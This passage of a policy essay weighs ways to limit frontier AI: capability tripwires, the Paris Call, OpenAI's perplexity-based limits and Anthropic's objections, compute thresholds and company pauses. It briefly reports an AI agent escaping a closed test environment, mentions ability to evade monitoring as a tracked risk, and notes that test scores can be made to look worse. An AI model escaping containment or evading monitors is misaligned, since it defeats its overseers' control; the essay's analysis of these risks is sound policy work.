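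A limit tied to measured capability could tighten without another conference. Governments would agree in advance what precautions a model needs if it can do some dangerous task, and those precautions would apply as soon as a developer's tests showed that ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a sketch of such "tripwires", which recommends making educated guesses about where to put them and refining the guesses over time, since companies are not waiting for consensus before they build larger systems.

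The weak point is measuring capabilities. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to do what policymakers expect of them. Developers also have an interest in low scores. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the rule will stay loose while the danger grows, even though everyone formally complies with it.

Finally, a few willing governments could make a deep agreement and admit others later. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is the right size for this strategy but too shallow. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the text sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA said it lacks teeth. The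 United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Starting with a small group and adding countries later is difficult with AI, because a group without the countries that build the most advanced models has little to restrain. Recruiting companies directly, as the Paris Call did, partly avoids this problem. Members could also copy the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol and sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. That would give outsiders a reason to join, but only if the group included the main chip suppliers. Amodei favours keeping American export controls on China while seeking cooperation with it on safety. An offer to lift the controls in return for joining might bring China in, but the controls give it no reason to join if they would stay in place whatever it did.

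### A test among companies

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under its two principles, as described in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

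Supporters of modest red lines hope to start with weak limits and tighten them later. Altman and Brockman's proposal would start with limits tight enough to restrain companies and then loosen them. The order matters most when talks fail, because the existing limit then stays in force, even if it is weak. Starting with a tight limit would therefore keep companies restrained until they agreed that the safeguards were good enough. However, the first deal would be much harder to reach, because companies would have to accept real restraint immediately.

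OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal until someone sets a numerical limit, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a developer that had to prove its safeguards would face a real constraint.

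#### What to measure

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, published the company's scores on 22 November and suggested common limits based on them.

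On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomes shared measures and says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The measure covers pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, but not the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks. *Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit* (title translated, 2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal score for overall ability.

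| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Overall ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points to an OpenAI graph that shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have restrained nobody while AI improved enormously.

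Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

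Both objections resemble the problem with the SALT freeze, which counted only launchers, so the superpowers competed in warheads. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking more measures makes evasion harder but gives the companies more to argue about. Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare across companies because each trains on different data and divides text into different units.

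Limits on computing power, a common alternative, could miss some of the most capable models in the world. According to Machine Heart, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. A rule that applied only above that figure would not have covered them.

#### What the companies have given up

OpenAI published its scores even though Pachocki accepted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own within two weeks. A disclosure that puts a company at a disadvantage is better evidence of good faith than a declaration of principle. But neither company has yet accepted a common limit, and sharing information is much easier than holding back a product.

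Both have also slowed some of their own work unilaterally. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

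The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company. Häggström estimates, on assumptions meant to be generous, that it would take six more generations of models for AI to pass beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, while the waits in Amodei's proposed law would gain 12 to 18 months, though companies would still make some progress during them. Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. The enforcement school would expect this difference between what a company does alone and what it would accept if its rivals were bound too.

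A company's preferred limit may also reflect its position in the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei first called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A rule that slows everyone can protect whoever is ahead, so companies that are behind have reason to resist it or demand different terms, even if they agree about the danger.

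Anthropic and OpenAI can ask a single government to make the rule binding on both of them. If Congress passed Amodei's waiting period, each company could wait 60 days knowing that its American rivals would face penalties for not waiting. No government has that authority over the United States and China, so they would have to arrange inspections and penalties themselves.
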